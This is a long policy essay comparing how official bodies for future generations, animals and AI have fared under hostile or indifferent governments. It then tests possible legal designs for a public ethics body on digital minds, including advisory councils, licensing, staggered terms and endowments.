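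A body that exists only on paper stays inactive unless someone is willing to appoint its members. The American health department left its lapsed Ethics Advisory Board dormant for at least thirteen years. The German council was easy to revive partly because the government had been slow to fill it rather than hostile to it.

An emptied body can also be useful to its opponents. Between June 2025 and March 2026, Kennedy's appointees used ACIP's name and legal standing to weaken recommendations that earlier members had made. This would have been harder if the committee had closed in 2025 and Kennedy had needed Congress to give a new one the same powers.

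A later secretary could appoint a qualified committee within months, but might find it harder to restore trust. At the conference where Walensky spoke, Demetre Daskalakis, the chief medical officer of a New York health centre, advised doctors to check updates on the CDC's website against other sources before believing them.

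## Bodies for future generations, animals and AI

A body for digital minds would speak for beings that cannot vote and deal with an industry that changes within months. No government seems to have had a body that does both. But Israel, Hungary and Wales have each given future generations an official representative, and Britain has had two national bodies for animals. Britain and the United States have set up a series of bodies on AI since 2018.

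| Body | Legal basis | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Commission for Future Generations, Israel | Act of 2001 | Ended in 2006 |
| Ombudsman for Future Generations, Hungary | Act of 2007 | Deputy post in a larger office since 2012 |
| Future Generations Commissioner, Wales | Act of 2015 | Still working |
| Farm Animal Welfare Council, Britain | Government decision of 1979 | Committee inside a department since 2011 |
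| Animal Sentience Committee, Britain | Act of 2022 | Still working |
| Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, Britain | Government decision of 2018 | Lost its board in 2023 and its name in 2024 |
| AI Safety Institute, Britain | Government decision of 2023 | Renamed in 2025 |
| AI Safety Institute, US | Government decision of 2023 | Renamed and redirected in 2025 |
| National AI Advisory Committee, US | Act of 2020 | No meetings scheduled in July 2026 |
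| Super Intelligence Force, US | President's announcement of 2026 | Still working |

### Israel left the post empty

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created its Commission for Future Generations in 2001 and gave it unusual access to lawmaking. According to the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017), the commissioner could examine any bill or regulation that might harm future generations, speak about it in committee and attach an opinion to it. The commission could also initiate bills, according to a 2016 paper published by the World Future Council, which promotes such institutions. The commission's subjects included the environment, natural resources and science.

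A special committee of Knesset members chose the commissioner, Shlomo Shoham, a former legal adviser to the parliament's law committee. His term ended in 2006, and the Knesset did not appoint a successor. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development attributes this to the commission's cost and to complaints that it interfered in the work of parliament. The Knesset had largely asked for that interference, since the commission's main power was to raise objections while members were trying to pass laws. Using this power annoyed the members, who also decided whether the commission continued.

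Members could stop the commission without repealing anything, because it had only one commissioner and a single vacancy was enough. Germany's Ethics Council, by contrast, kept four members through its gap in 2024.

### Hungary kept the task and demoted the ombudsman

Hungary's parliament created an ombudsman for future generations in 2007, after lobbying by the environmental group Protect the Future and with strong support from President László Sólyom. Parliament elected Sándor Fülöp to the post in May 2008, and by the end of that year he had an office of about forty people. He was one of four parliamentary commissioners, and the others dealt with civil rights, minority rights and privacy.

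Sólyom, the ombudsman's strongest supporter, left office in August 2010, a few months after the Fidesz party and its ally had won two-thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to rewrite the constitution. Their new constitution took effect in January 2012. According to the Library of the Hungarian Parliament, it makes one commissioner responsible for protecting fundamental rights, with deputies who look after future generations and national minorities.

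Fülöp became one of these deputies, with more limited powers than before. He resigned on 29 August 2012, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's *Deputy Commissioner leaves Office*. *The Role of the Ombudsman*, published by the Office of the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights, links his departure to the merger. His successor, Marcel Szabó, started in October 2012 and left four years later to become a judge of the Constitutional Court. The post still exists, and parliament still elects its holder.

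The ombudsman's legal position improved on paper, because the constitution now provides for the deputy's task, which rested on an ordinary act in 2007. But he lost his separate office. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025), a human rights group, considers that the larger office has also become less independent. It reports that the governing majority merged more bodies into the office, including the ones responsible for discrimination cases and for complaints against the police. The international body that assesses such offices concluded that the commissioner's conduct had compromised compliance with United Nations principles.

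The merger was part of a general weakening of checks on the government, so it is poor evidence of hostility to future generations in particular. But it does show that even a constitutional provision offers little protection when one side has enough votes to write the constitution.

### Wales has kept its commissioner

The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires public bodies to set objectives for the country's long-term well-being. Minnis (2026), in *The Well-being of Future Generations Act*, describes two overseers, the Future Generations Commissioner and the Auditor General. The commissioner serves for seven years, advises public bodies and can review how they make decisions. Public bodies must follow the commissioner's recommendations or explain why not. The commissioner cannot stop a bill or a project, and so gives politicians less reason for resentment than Israel's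 commissioner did.

Politicians have also complained that the arrangement is too weak. In March 2026 a committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, published a review of the act's first ten years. The committee said that progress had been slow and uneven, that few people had heard of the act, and that public bodies still put short-term budget pressures first (Senedd, *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised*, 2026). It wanted the next government to reform the act before the 2030 election.

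That month, a Welsh Government minister defended the commissioner in a written answer, the Senedd's *WQ98173* (2026), calling the role a foundational part of carrying out the act and crediting it with helping to bring about a 2023 duty on socially responsible procurement. Labour was praising its own work, since it had created the post and had led every Welsh government since 1999.

Only the Conservatives' threat came from outside. The Welsh Conservatives (2026) promised in their manifesto for the May 2026 Senedd election to abolish the commissioner's post and office as part of cutting waste. The post survived the election. In July, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026) set out plans for working under the new government, which must set its own well-being objectives and publish a report on future trends within a year of the election. The commissioner's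 staff help to prepare that report.

The Conservatives would have needed an act of the Senedd to carry out their promise. The Senedd has only one chamber, like New Zealand's parliament, but no party won a majority in its first six elections, so repeal would normally need votes from at least two parties. Until 2026, the party that created the commissioner was always in government. The Welsh record is therefore much like that of the French ethics committee under Mitterrand, and the commissioner has only just begun to face a government without that party.

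### Two British bodies for animals

The British government set up the Farm Animal Welfare Council in 1979 without a statute. The council became known for the Five Freedoms, a list of conditions that farm animals should live in, such as freedom from hunger and from pain. In 2010 the coalition government included the council in its cuts to public bodies. In April 2011 it became the Farm Animal Welfare Committee, a group of experts inside the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra). In 2019 Defra widened the committee's remit to include pets and other animals in human care, and renamed it the Animal Welfare Committee.

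In 2011 the council lost its independence from ministers but kept the same work, the same kind of members and, for eight years, the same initials. The change probably made little difference to the animals, though a committee inside a department is less free to embarrass that department.

The Animal Sentience Committee has a firmer basis, because the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 obliges the environment secretary to maintain it. In 2017 members of parliament had voted against copying a European treaty clause on animal sentience into British law, and protests from charities and newspapers led ministers to promise a law of their own. The committee can examine any policy of the British government, before or after ministers adopt it, and report on whether they properly considered the effects on animals.

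The act treats vertebrates, octopuses and their relatives, and crustaceans such as crabs and lobsters as sentient. The Animal Sentience Committee therefore does not have to settle which animals have feelings, the most divisive question in its field. It describes its subject as the welfare of the animals the act covers, and expressly leaves out the definition and philosophical meaning of sentience. Members of an ethics body for digital minds could hardly avoid deciding which ones have feelings unless a legislature had already done so.

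Ministers must answer each report in a written statement to parliament within three months, apparently not counting parliament's breaks. According to Beyond the Vote (2025), the committee published a report on the Online Safety Act, a law on internet content, on 23 October 2024, and the reply reached parliament on 12 February 2025. The reply came from the technology department, which would otherwise have had little reason to write about animals.

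By April 2026 the committee listed ten reports and six government replies. The four unanswered reports covered veterinary medicines, animal attractions abroad, lead ammunition and glue traps for rodents, and the last two had come out only in March. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from the Animal Sentience Committee regarding their two new reports* (2026) gives 8 and 9 July as the due dates for replies to the March reports. Defra posted the glue traps reply on 7 September, according to the UK government's *Government response to the Animal Sentience Committee’s views on the Glue Traps* (2026), though ministers may have given it to parliament earlier.

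The government must reply to the committee's formal reports, but it doesn't have to agree with them. In February 2026 the committee sent parliament an opinion by two of its members, Meredith and Hawkins (2026), on how laws define animals, with a note that no government reply was required. It lists six other letters, on subjects from food labels to planning policy. But unlike the American commissions that could demand a response, this committee has no end date, so it can keep pressing ministers.

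The committee has also survived the change from the Conservative government that passed the act to the Labour government that took office in July 2024. That was an easy test, because Labour had wanted such a law too. A hostile minister could still weaken the committee without a bill, because the environment secretary appoints its members and Defra hosts it.

### AI bodies that changed their names

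Britain's first national body for AI ethics was the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The government launched it in 2018, inside the digital ministry, and said it would later establish the centre in statute to secure its independence, but no bill followed. The centre worked on subjects such as bias in algorithms, with an advisory board of outside experts. Ministers let the board's term run out in September 2023, and in February 2024 they renamed the centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, a team within the technology department.

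In November 2023, UK ministers opened the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. The Labour government inherited it in 2024, and in February 2025 renamed it the AI Security Institute and focused it on threats such as cyberattacks and crime. Labour, too, had talked of giving the institute a basis in law, but no such law seems to have passed.

The American institute changed more sharply. President Biden's administration set it up in late 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, following an executive order on AI. In October 2024 more than sixty companies and other organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, asked Congress to establish the institute permanently by statute. Congress had not done so when Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's order.

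In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to a presentation by NIST (2026), its aims are now to spread AI through the American economy, encourage other countries to adopt American AI, follow the competition with China, and protect American systems from attack. In 2026 NIST also removed "safety" from the name of the group of outside organisations that works with it, as FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports.

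The government kept the office rather than abolishing it, because it had uses for one that could examine AI models. But an ethics body's purpose matters more than its office. If a later government turned a body for the welfare of digital minds into one for promoting their sale, keeping the staff would do little to protect those minds.

### A statute without meetings

Congress created one AI body by statute, the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advises the president on subjects including American competitiveness, jobs, legal rights and progress towards artificial general intelligence. The act that founded it was part of a large defence bill, which Trump vetoed for unrelated reasons. Congress overrode the veto on 1 January 2021. (FedScoop incorrectly credits Trump with signing the act.) The committee first met sixteen months later, in May 2022.

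The act frees the committee from the two-year limit that ended the presidential bioethics commissions. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter* (2024) describes the committee's duration as continuing, though the charter, filed on 13 September 2024, needs renewal after four years. The committee costs about $750,000 a year to run, plus two staff, and should meet at least twice a year. The commerce secretary appoints nine to thirty-five members, who serve at the secretary's discretion.

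In January 2025, as Trump began his second term, the committee voted for a list of ten priorities for him. When NIST updated its page on the committee, *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, on 22 July 2026, the committee had no meetings scheduled. The page didn't list the members either, though readers could write to the committee for a list. The committee is close to dormant, but it may yet revive, since NIST was still accepting nominations.

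In about October 2024, an advisory committee of outside experts began studying how the federal government could use AI responsibly. It had no statute of its own, so the next administration could close it with a letter. Its members learned by email on 25 February 2025 that the government had ended it, according to The Fulcrum. Another AI committee left over from the Biden administration did have a statute, and it continued to exist legally but apparently stopped meeting.

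The advisory committee's legal existence could still matter. In January 2026, the House Science Committee's *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026) announced a hearing to help prepare the renewal of the act that established it. Congress could use that bill to strengthen the advisory committee or to drop it.

### The president's own task force

Trump meanwhile created a body that suited him better, the Super Intelligence Force, which he announced in a social media post on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and officials from the Pentagon and the federal personnel office. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

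The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October, eleven days after the announcement. It adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. The members discussed no new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). They commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biological risks, and the control and accountability of models. None of this covers what people might owe to AI systems.

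The task force also oversees a voluntary accord that AI companies signed in September. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that on 3 December the task force's chairs and company leaders set deadlines for four of the accord's goals, including that companies hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. So far the task force has done more in two months than the statutory committee seems to have done in a year and a half. It has the president's attention, and its members run agencies. Both advantages will probably end when he leaves office, because all four of its leaders serve at his pleasure and no act of Congress requires his successor to keep the task force.

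### Who defended them, and what closure cost

Future people and animals cannot complain, as fertility patients can if their clinic loses its licence, so the bodies that represent them depend on others to object. In Hungary, those others were an environmental group and a president who had left office before the merger. In Wales, the government that created the commissioner was still in office and accountable for the post. Animals have the widest support, since Britain has large animal charities whose members vote.

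The American AI institute had powerful allies among the companies whose models it tested. They had reasons to like a government office with technical skill, which could reassure customers and head off stricter rules. They may have helped to keep some of the institute's work going, but they did not save its original purpose, and there is no sign that they fought hard for it. A body that told the same companies to treat their AI systems differently would cost them money, so they would be more likely to ask for its closure than for a statute to protect it.

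Governments lost very little by closing any of these bodies. No clinic, farm or laboratory had to stop work when Israel's commissioner left, and the Welsh Conservatives could present abolition as a saving. Members of the Knesset even benefited from the end of the commission, because they faced fewer objections to their bills. The easiest course for the American government was to leave its idle advisory committee on the books, because repeal would take time in Congress.

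Legal form made some difference. All five bodies that executives created before 2026 have since closed or changed their names, and most lost some independence or part of their purpose. Of the five statutory bodies, the Welsh commissioner and the Animal Sentience Committee work much as their founders intended, one ended, one became a deputy's post, and one still exists but has no scheduled meetings. These are well-known cases from a handful of countries, so the proportions mean little. The two American committees are better evidence because the same administration dealt with both at about the same time.

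Britain's Animal Sentience Committee and the American advisory committee were both created by statute, but only the British one is plainly at work, which suggests that the difficulty of repeal is not all that matters. Ministers promised the British law after a public outcry, whereas the American provision passed deep inside a defence bill, and few voters can have known about it. Part of the reason may be that the British committee has not yet faced a hostile government, while the American one serves a president who rejected much of his predecessor's policy on AI. Still, the result is what one would expect if a statute keeps a body in existence but the body depends on public support to stay active.

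The AI industry changes quickly, which creates a difficulty that bioethics commissions seldom had. Each new wave of AI gave ministers a defensible reason to replace an existing body with one named after the latest concern, from data ethics to safety to security. A statute makes such replacements slower, but it also delays the start of a new body's work. The American committee first met sixteen months after its act, and by the end of one three-year term the models it was advising on had changed greatly.

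## Designs for a digital-minds ethics body, tested against a hostile government

No government seems to have created a public body for digital minds. Several philosophers have argued for official precautions, but few have said what legal form such a body should take.

### Who has proposed what

*The Edge of Sentience* (Birch, 2024) proposes that companies should need a licence if they try to create an artificial sentience candidate, or if their work carries even a small risk of creating one. Birch calls a system a sentience candidate if the evidence suggests a realistic possibility that it can feel pleasure or pain, and is rich enough to show what might harm it. To get a licence, companies would have to sign up to a code of good practice. The scheme is modelled on the regulation of British animal research, where scientists must justify their plans to independent panels. Birch leaves open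 which body would issue the licences and who would appoint its members.

Birch discusses two other plans. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who served on the European Commission's expert group on AI from 2018 to 2020, wants a global ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial experience or knowingly risks doing so. The philosopher Susan Schneider wants developers to routinely test sophisticated AI for consciousness, and wants any system that may be conscious to have the same legal protection as other sentient beings. Somebody would have to enforce the ban or judge the tests, but as Birch describes them, neither plan includes a public body to do this.

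*The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026) rates how prepared 31 jurisdictions are for the possibility of sentient AI. Britain came first with 49 out of 100, partly because it has the Animal Sentience Committee, a model that Rost suggests could in principle extend to non-biological beings. The scores are rough because a language model helped to produce them. Rost also cites Jeff Sebo and Robert Long, who argue that by 2030 people should recognise a duty to give AI systems moral consideration. Their argument supports acting soon, but it doesn't favour any particular kind of body.

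An American bill with a different purpose comes closest to a complete legal design. In July 2026 Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Raphael Warnock, a Democrat, introduced the *Human Dignity and Emerging Technologies Act* (2026), which would create a United States Commission on Human Dignity to study AI, robotics and biotechnology. The commission could only advise, and its main duty would be to defend the dignity of human beings, whom the bill defines as "unique, embodied, and endowed with a rational and moral nature". It could presumably still report on digital minds, since it would study the bioethical implications of AI, but its founding purpose would give it no reason to defend their interests.

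The bill contains several of the protections that earlier bodies lacked. The commission would belong to the legislative branch, so no department would host it. Its 17 members would serve five-year terms and stay on until their successors arrived. They would elect their own chair, and nobody could remove a member without cause.

The commission might still lean towards the president. The two parties always divide the twelve congressional seats equally and the president fills the other five, so the president's party can choose 11 of the 17 members, more than the nine needed for a meeting. Julian Jonker, a business ethics scholar quoted in States Newsroom's *Bipartisan US Senate proposal on AI ethics panel good step but incomplete* (2026), warns that the commission could turn out "fairly partisan" because one party now controls the whole government, but the imbalance doesn't depend on who controls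 Congress.

The commission would close on 1 October 2032. According to the sponsors' summary, *Human Dignity and Emerging Technologies Act* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026), this would let Congress reconsider the commission's usefulness as the technology develops. The bill authorises $2 million a year only through fiscal year 2031, which ends a year before the commission would close. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

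### Capron's and Caplan's design briefs

Two bioethicists have described in more detail how to build a durable commission, though both had an American bioethics commission in mind. Capron wants Congress to create a permanent commission whose members the president would appoint to staggered terms. The act would assign the commission specific tasks to start with, and the president or the commission could add others. Members would come from the public, and each affected agency would appoint a liaison officer to supply information about the agency's work. Capron would leave specialist knowledge to staff, consultants and witnesses, because members have to reach conclusions that the public can follow.

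Arthur Caplan trusted presidents less. Writing in Issues in Science and Technology while Bush's council was at work, he proposed a commission in which the president and Congress would appoint only a minority of the members. Non-political institutions such as the National Academies would appoint the rest, and Congress would approve the chair. The commission would have a professional staff and "a real budget", and it would last longer than any presidential or congressional term.

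In eighteen years on the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, Capron saw a drawback of letting outside institutions appoint members. Five health care associations name three-quarters of the commission's thirty members, and he found that deliberation works very differently when members feel accountable to outside organisations.

A legislature setting up a digital-minds body could reduce this problem by choosing institutions with no stake in AI, but the members might then know too little about it. Vardit Ravitsky, who heads the Hastings Center, told States Newsroom that AI developers should take part in Cruz and Warnock's commission because its members need some understanding of the technology. On a digital-minds body, developers would be judging their own employers' products. They could instead appear as witnesses, the role Capron prefers for experts in general.

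### A council that no government created

Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics has no political appointees. The trustees of the Nuffield Foundation, a charity, set it up in May 1991 with money for three years. The Medical Research Council, a public research funder, was sceptical at first because experience abroad had made it doubt that formal national bodies were useful, according to the Nuffield Council. The Medical Research Council had changed its mind by the end of the three years.

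The foundation, the Medical Research Council and Wellcome, another charity, have funded the council together since 1994. Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Funding* describes a rolling five-year arrangement that currently runs to the end of 2028. The council has lasted 35 years and three changes of the main governing party without a statute or a government order.

Its position also has drawbacks, because ministers don't have to answer its reports and companies don't have to give it information. A similar council on digital minds would also need funders with no stake in its conclusions. AI companies might well offer money, but a council that accepted it would struggle to persuade anyone that their systems had no feelings.

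### The test

Suppose a new government thinks the idea of a suffering computer is absurd and wants to close or silence the digital-minds ethics body. In the United States, it holds the presidency and narrow majorities in both chambers of Congress. In a parliamentary system, it has a majority in the lower house, as British governments usually do. In both cases, it stays in office for four years.

The body could have any of five designs: a commission created by executive order or cabinet decision, a statutory advisory council, a licensing authority, a private council like Nuffield's, or an existing statutory body that the legislature has given a new duty to consider digital minds.

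Several existing or proposed bodies could take on such a duty. Parliament would have to amend the act behind Britain's Animal Sentience Committee, which covers only animals. Germany's Ethics Council could study digital minds without a change in the law, since it chooses its own topics and has already written about AI, but it could just as freely drop the subject.

In June 2026, a US House committee approved a bill to write the federal AI standards office into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) describes a more ambitious bill that would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause the development of advanced AI. The pause makes that bill much less likely to pass soon.

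### Month one: revocation

The commission created by the executive fails immediately, because a president or cabinet can close it without a legislative vote. Its supporters would have no time to organise, as New Zealand's Bioethics Council found in 2009.

The government cannot revoke a statute, but it can try to dismiss the members of a body created by one. Under current removal law, an American president could dismiss the members of a licensing authority at will. Members of an advisory council are safer if the statute protects them and the council reports to Congress. Capron's commission, whose members the president appoints, would be more exposed than one in the legislative branch. In a parliamentary system, members' protection depends on the founding act. Germany's act has no provision for dismissing members, so a hostile minister there would have to wait for their terms to end.

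A new duty for an existing body would also formally survive the first month. To weaken it, the government would only need a cooperative head of that body, who could assign the whole subject to one junior official. The private council would have nothing for the government to revoke.

### Year one: the budget

An American advisory council needs new money every year, and either chamber of Congress or the president can refuse it. In practice, Congress funds the government through a few large bills, and few members would hold one up over the council's $2 million, so a committee chair could drop the money with little opposition. A president might also delay the money if a department hosted the council.

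In a parliamentary system, the government can defund a council even more easily. If a British department paid for the council, ministers could cut its grant without a separate vote. Germany's arrangement is safer because the Bundestag pays for the Ethics Council from its own budget. A hostile coalition would need its members to vote for the cut, though a coalition with a majority could still pass it.

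A legislature could protect the council by giving it an endowment at the start. An endowment of $50 million, paying out 4 per cent a year, would provide the $2 million a year that Cruz and Warnock propose. A later government could take back what was left, but it would generally need a new law to do so. It would be hard to get a legislature to set aside 25 years' worth of spending for a subject that many of its members may find strange.

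A licensing authority could fund itself from fees, as Britain's fertility regulator mostly does. The founding act would have to let it keep the fees and raise them with inflation. If ministers had to approve every increase, they could refuse and let inflation gradually erode its income.

The duty given to an existing body is the easiest to underfund, because its cost is hidden in a larger budget. The head of that body might even prefer to spend the money on something else. A separate budget line would at least make the cut visible.

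The private council would lose only the money that came from public funders. A five-year grant would cover a whole four-year term if it began no more than a year before the government took office. Otherwise it would come up for renewal during the term, and a public research funder might decline to renew it to avoid displeasing its minister.

### Year two: expired seats

By now some members' terms have run out. If the act lets them stay on until their successors take office, the government cannot empty the council by refusing to replace them. It can still appoint people who agree with it, and how many seats it can fill this way depends on the length of the terms.

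If terms last T years and end at regular intervals, a government that fills every vacancy will have appointed g/T of the members after g years. With four-year terms, that is half the members after two years and all of them after four. Reagan appointed most of the President's Commission sooner than this formula predicts because many of its seats opened at the same time.

Staggered terms alone therefore don't protect a council for a government's full term. With seven-year terms, a four-year government would still fill 57 per cent of the seats. Terms would have to last at least eight years to stop it from appointing a majority, and even with eight-year terms, a government that won a second election could replace every member.

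Dividing the appointments does little to slow this where the same majority controls both shares, as in Germany. In the United States, the president could fill only five of the 17 seats on Cruz and Warnock's commission. All the terms would also start at about the same time, so a president who took office in January 2029 would inherit members with more than three years left to serve.

Caplan's rule offers stronger protection, because no government could appoint a majority of members, however long it stayed in power. But in the United States the rule could probably work only for an advisory body. The Constitution reserves the appointment of officials with significant executive power to the president, the courts and heads of departments, so the National Academies could not appoint the members of a licensing authority. A parliament without that constitutional limit could let national academies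 appoint them, though it could also revoke that power.

### Year three: a repeal bill

An American repeal bill needs a majority in the House and the president's signature. In the Senate it usually needs 60 of the 100 votes to end debate, though a majority can change that practice. A government with a narrow majority would need several opposition senators, who might agree if the bill contained something they wanted. A clause abolishing the council could also pass unnoticed inside a large defence or spending bill. A clause in such a bill created the American AI advisory committee.

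A British government needs a majority in the Commons and enough parliamentary time to repeal the body's statute. The House of Lords can delay most bills by about a year, so a repeal bill introduced in the third year of the government's term could still become law before the next election. In a country with a single-chamber parliament, such as New Zealand, the government could pass the bill in days.

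If an ethics body had a sunset clause, a hostile government would only have to wait for it to expire. A president who takes office in January 2029 would still be in office in October 2032, when Cruz and Warnock's commission is due to close. Congress could extend it only by passing a new law, which the president could veto.

If the duty belongs to an existing body, the government can repeal the section that creates the duty and keep the rest of the law. The body's defenders might accept this to protect its other work. A private council has no statute to repeal, but a legislature could pass a law declaring that AI cannot be sentient, as bills in some American states would do. Officials could then treat any council's reports as irrelevant.

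| Design | Least an American government needs to stop its work | Least a British government needs | Likely state after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission created by the executive | The president's signature | A ministerial decision | Closed |
| Statutory advisory council | One chamber's refusal to fund it | A cut in its grant | Exists in law, with little money or new members |
| Licensing authority | Dismissal of its members | New appointees as terms end | Run by the government's appointees, or repealed |
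| New duty for an existing body | A cooperative head | A cooperative head | Duty still in law, little work done |
| Private council | Cannot stop it | Cannot stop it | Still publishing, without official attention |

These outcomes depend on the government caring enough to act at every step. An uninterested government would let the executive-created commission lapse under the American two-year rule, but would probably leave a funded statutory council alone.

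### What would need a licence?

A legislature that wanted to copy the protection that licensing gave Britain's fertility regulator would have to name an activity that needs permission. Birch admits that this is hard, because nobody can yet specify which kinds of AI research risk creating a being that can suffer.

One option is to require licences only for work with a recognisable path to sentience. This would include neuron-by-neuron copies of animal nervous systems, artificially evolved virtual nervous systems, and programs built to meet the conditions of a scientific theory of consciousness. The rule would cover some very simple programs but miss large language models, which have caused most of the public debate. Birch sees little commercial value in copying animal nervous systems. Closing the regulator for such work would affect only a few laboratories.

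The other option is to license large language models as well, which would bring in almost the whole AI industry. Birch thinks such broad licensing is acceptable if the demands are moderate. A company would explain why the benefits of its work might justify the risks, and an independent panel would assess the explanation. The company would also have to disclose how many sentience candidates it was creating, and publicly report at once any behaviour that scientists treat as a sign of sentience in animals.

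The wide version would affect enough people to be politically important, but they would care about getting permission, not about keeping the regulator that grants it. AI companies would be just as happy if the legislature abolished the requirement for permission, and they have a lot of money to lobby for that. Every British plan to close the fertility regulator kept the licences, but a government that thinks AI cannot suffer has no reason to do the same.

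Much then depends on whether unlicensed work stays illegal when the regulator has no members to grant licences. If it does, the industry would halt, so the government could not leave the seats vacant for long. This would protect the regulator from neglect, but it would also push legislators of every party towards repeal, including some who would have defended a harmless advisory council. In the United States, this could give the government the opposition votes it lacked in the Senate.

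The legislature could instead let existing licences continue automatically. This would avoid a crisis, but the regulator could then sit idle without outsiders noticing. A compromise might be to let existing licences continue while a second independent body handled applications for new kinds of work. Companies would still want a working regulator when they had something new to build, and nobody would have to shut down a service already in use.

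A licensing authority might still find some defenders. Companies that had already met the code could want their competitors to follow it too. The authority would also hold many companies' trade secrets, which would be awkward to hand over to another office. Some of the public may care as well. Rost cites a survey in which one in five American adults believed that some AI systems were already sentient, and 38 per cent supported legal rights for sentient AI. But people who give these answers are less likely to lobby a minister than patients whose treatment has stopped.

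Digital minds might object for themselves, which future generations and animals cannot do. But developers can train a system to plead for protection or to deny that it has feelings. Birch warns that language models learn from human writing and can imitate signs of feeling without having any, so their testimony would be weak evidence. A hostile government could dismiss it, perhaps correctly, as a product of training.

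For these reasons, licensing would protect a digital-minds body much less than it protected the fertility regulator. It could offer more protection if customers or foreign governments came to rely on the licence, since companies would then have a reason to defend the body.

### Should the body be hard to close?

Everything so far assumes that the body should survive, but one argument against this is that its founders could be wrong about sentience. Experts disagree even when they apply the same theory. Rost reports that a large group of researchers found no current system to be a strong candidate for consciousness, while two philosophers used one of the same theories to argue that some AI agents may already meet that theory's conditions. A permanent body founded now might choose its first members and methods from one side and defend that choice for decades.

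Errors in either direction would be harmful. If the body wrongly found that AI systems could not suffer, companies could cite its authority for as long as it lasted, and the systems might be worse off than with no body at all. Wrongly finding that they could suffer might persuade a government to restrict useful research or safety measures. Caviola and Saad's *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, found little agreement on whether work on AI safety and work on digital minds' welfare would help or hinder each other. One concern was that protecting AI systems could limit people's ability to control them.

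The other argument concerns democracy. If voters elect a government that openly promises to close the body, it is hard to see why an earlier majority should be able to stop it. The experts in Caviola and Saad's survey broadly expected the public to underestimate how much digital minds can suffer or benefit. Supporters could take this as a reason to insulate the body from public opinion. But the survey probably over-represented people who think digital minds are especially important, and if those people designed a body to resist public opinion, it would protect their mistakes as well as their insights.

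But delay also carries risks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that early decisions could have lasting effects on digital minds' welfare. Birch compares the situation to the 1950s, when governments could have stopped the intensive farming of fast-growing chickens before an industry came to depend on it. The main historical lesson in Birch's *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (2025) is that decision-makers have repeatedly neglected serious risks because they were too confident that sentience was absent. If that is right, a body that closes whenever officials feel confident would tend to close at the wrong times.

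A permanent body with a scheduled review of its mandate would answer part of both objections. Every five years, say, independent reviewers would examine its subject, methods and powers, and the legislature would decide whether to change them. Its findings about particular kinds of AI could also expire unless the members confirmed them in light of new evidence, so that the founders' views would not become permanent.

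The review could draw on Birch's approach to public decisions, in which governments revisit precautions periodically and whenever significant new evidence appears. A citizens' assembly would ask whether each measure is permissible in principle, adequate to the risk, no more burdensome than reasonably necessary, and consistent with how society treats similar risks. Since AI can change a great deal in five years, the body should be able to call an early review. If only ministers could call one, a hostile government could do so in its first month.

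The body and its mandate should continue after the review unless the legislature votes to change them. In the United States, 41 senators could then usually save the body by blocking a repeal, whereas under a sunset clause 41 could usually end it by blocking its renewal.

This would let a minority keep the body alive against the wishes of a majority, as the democratic objection warns. How much that matters depends on the body's powers. An advisory council would cost about $2 million a year and publish some reports that irritated the majority, but nobody would have to follow its advice. A licensing authority could hold back an industry on the basis of a disputed theory, so a legislature would have good reason to require a new vote on the authority's powers every few years, even if the advisory council never needed one.
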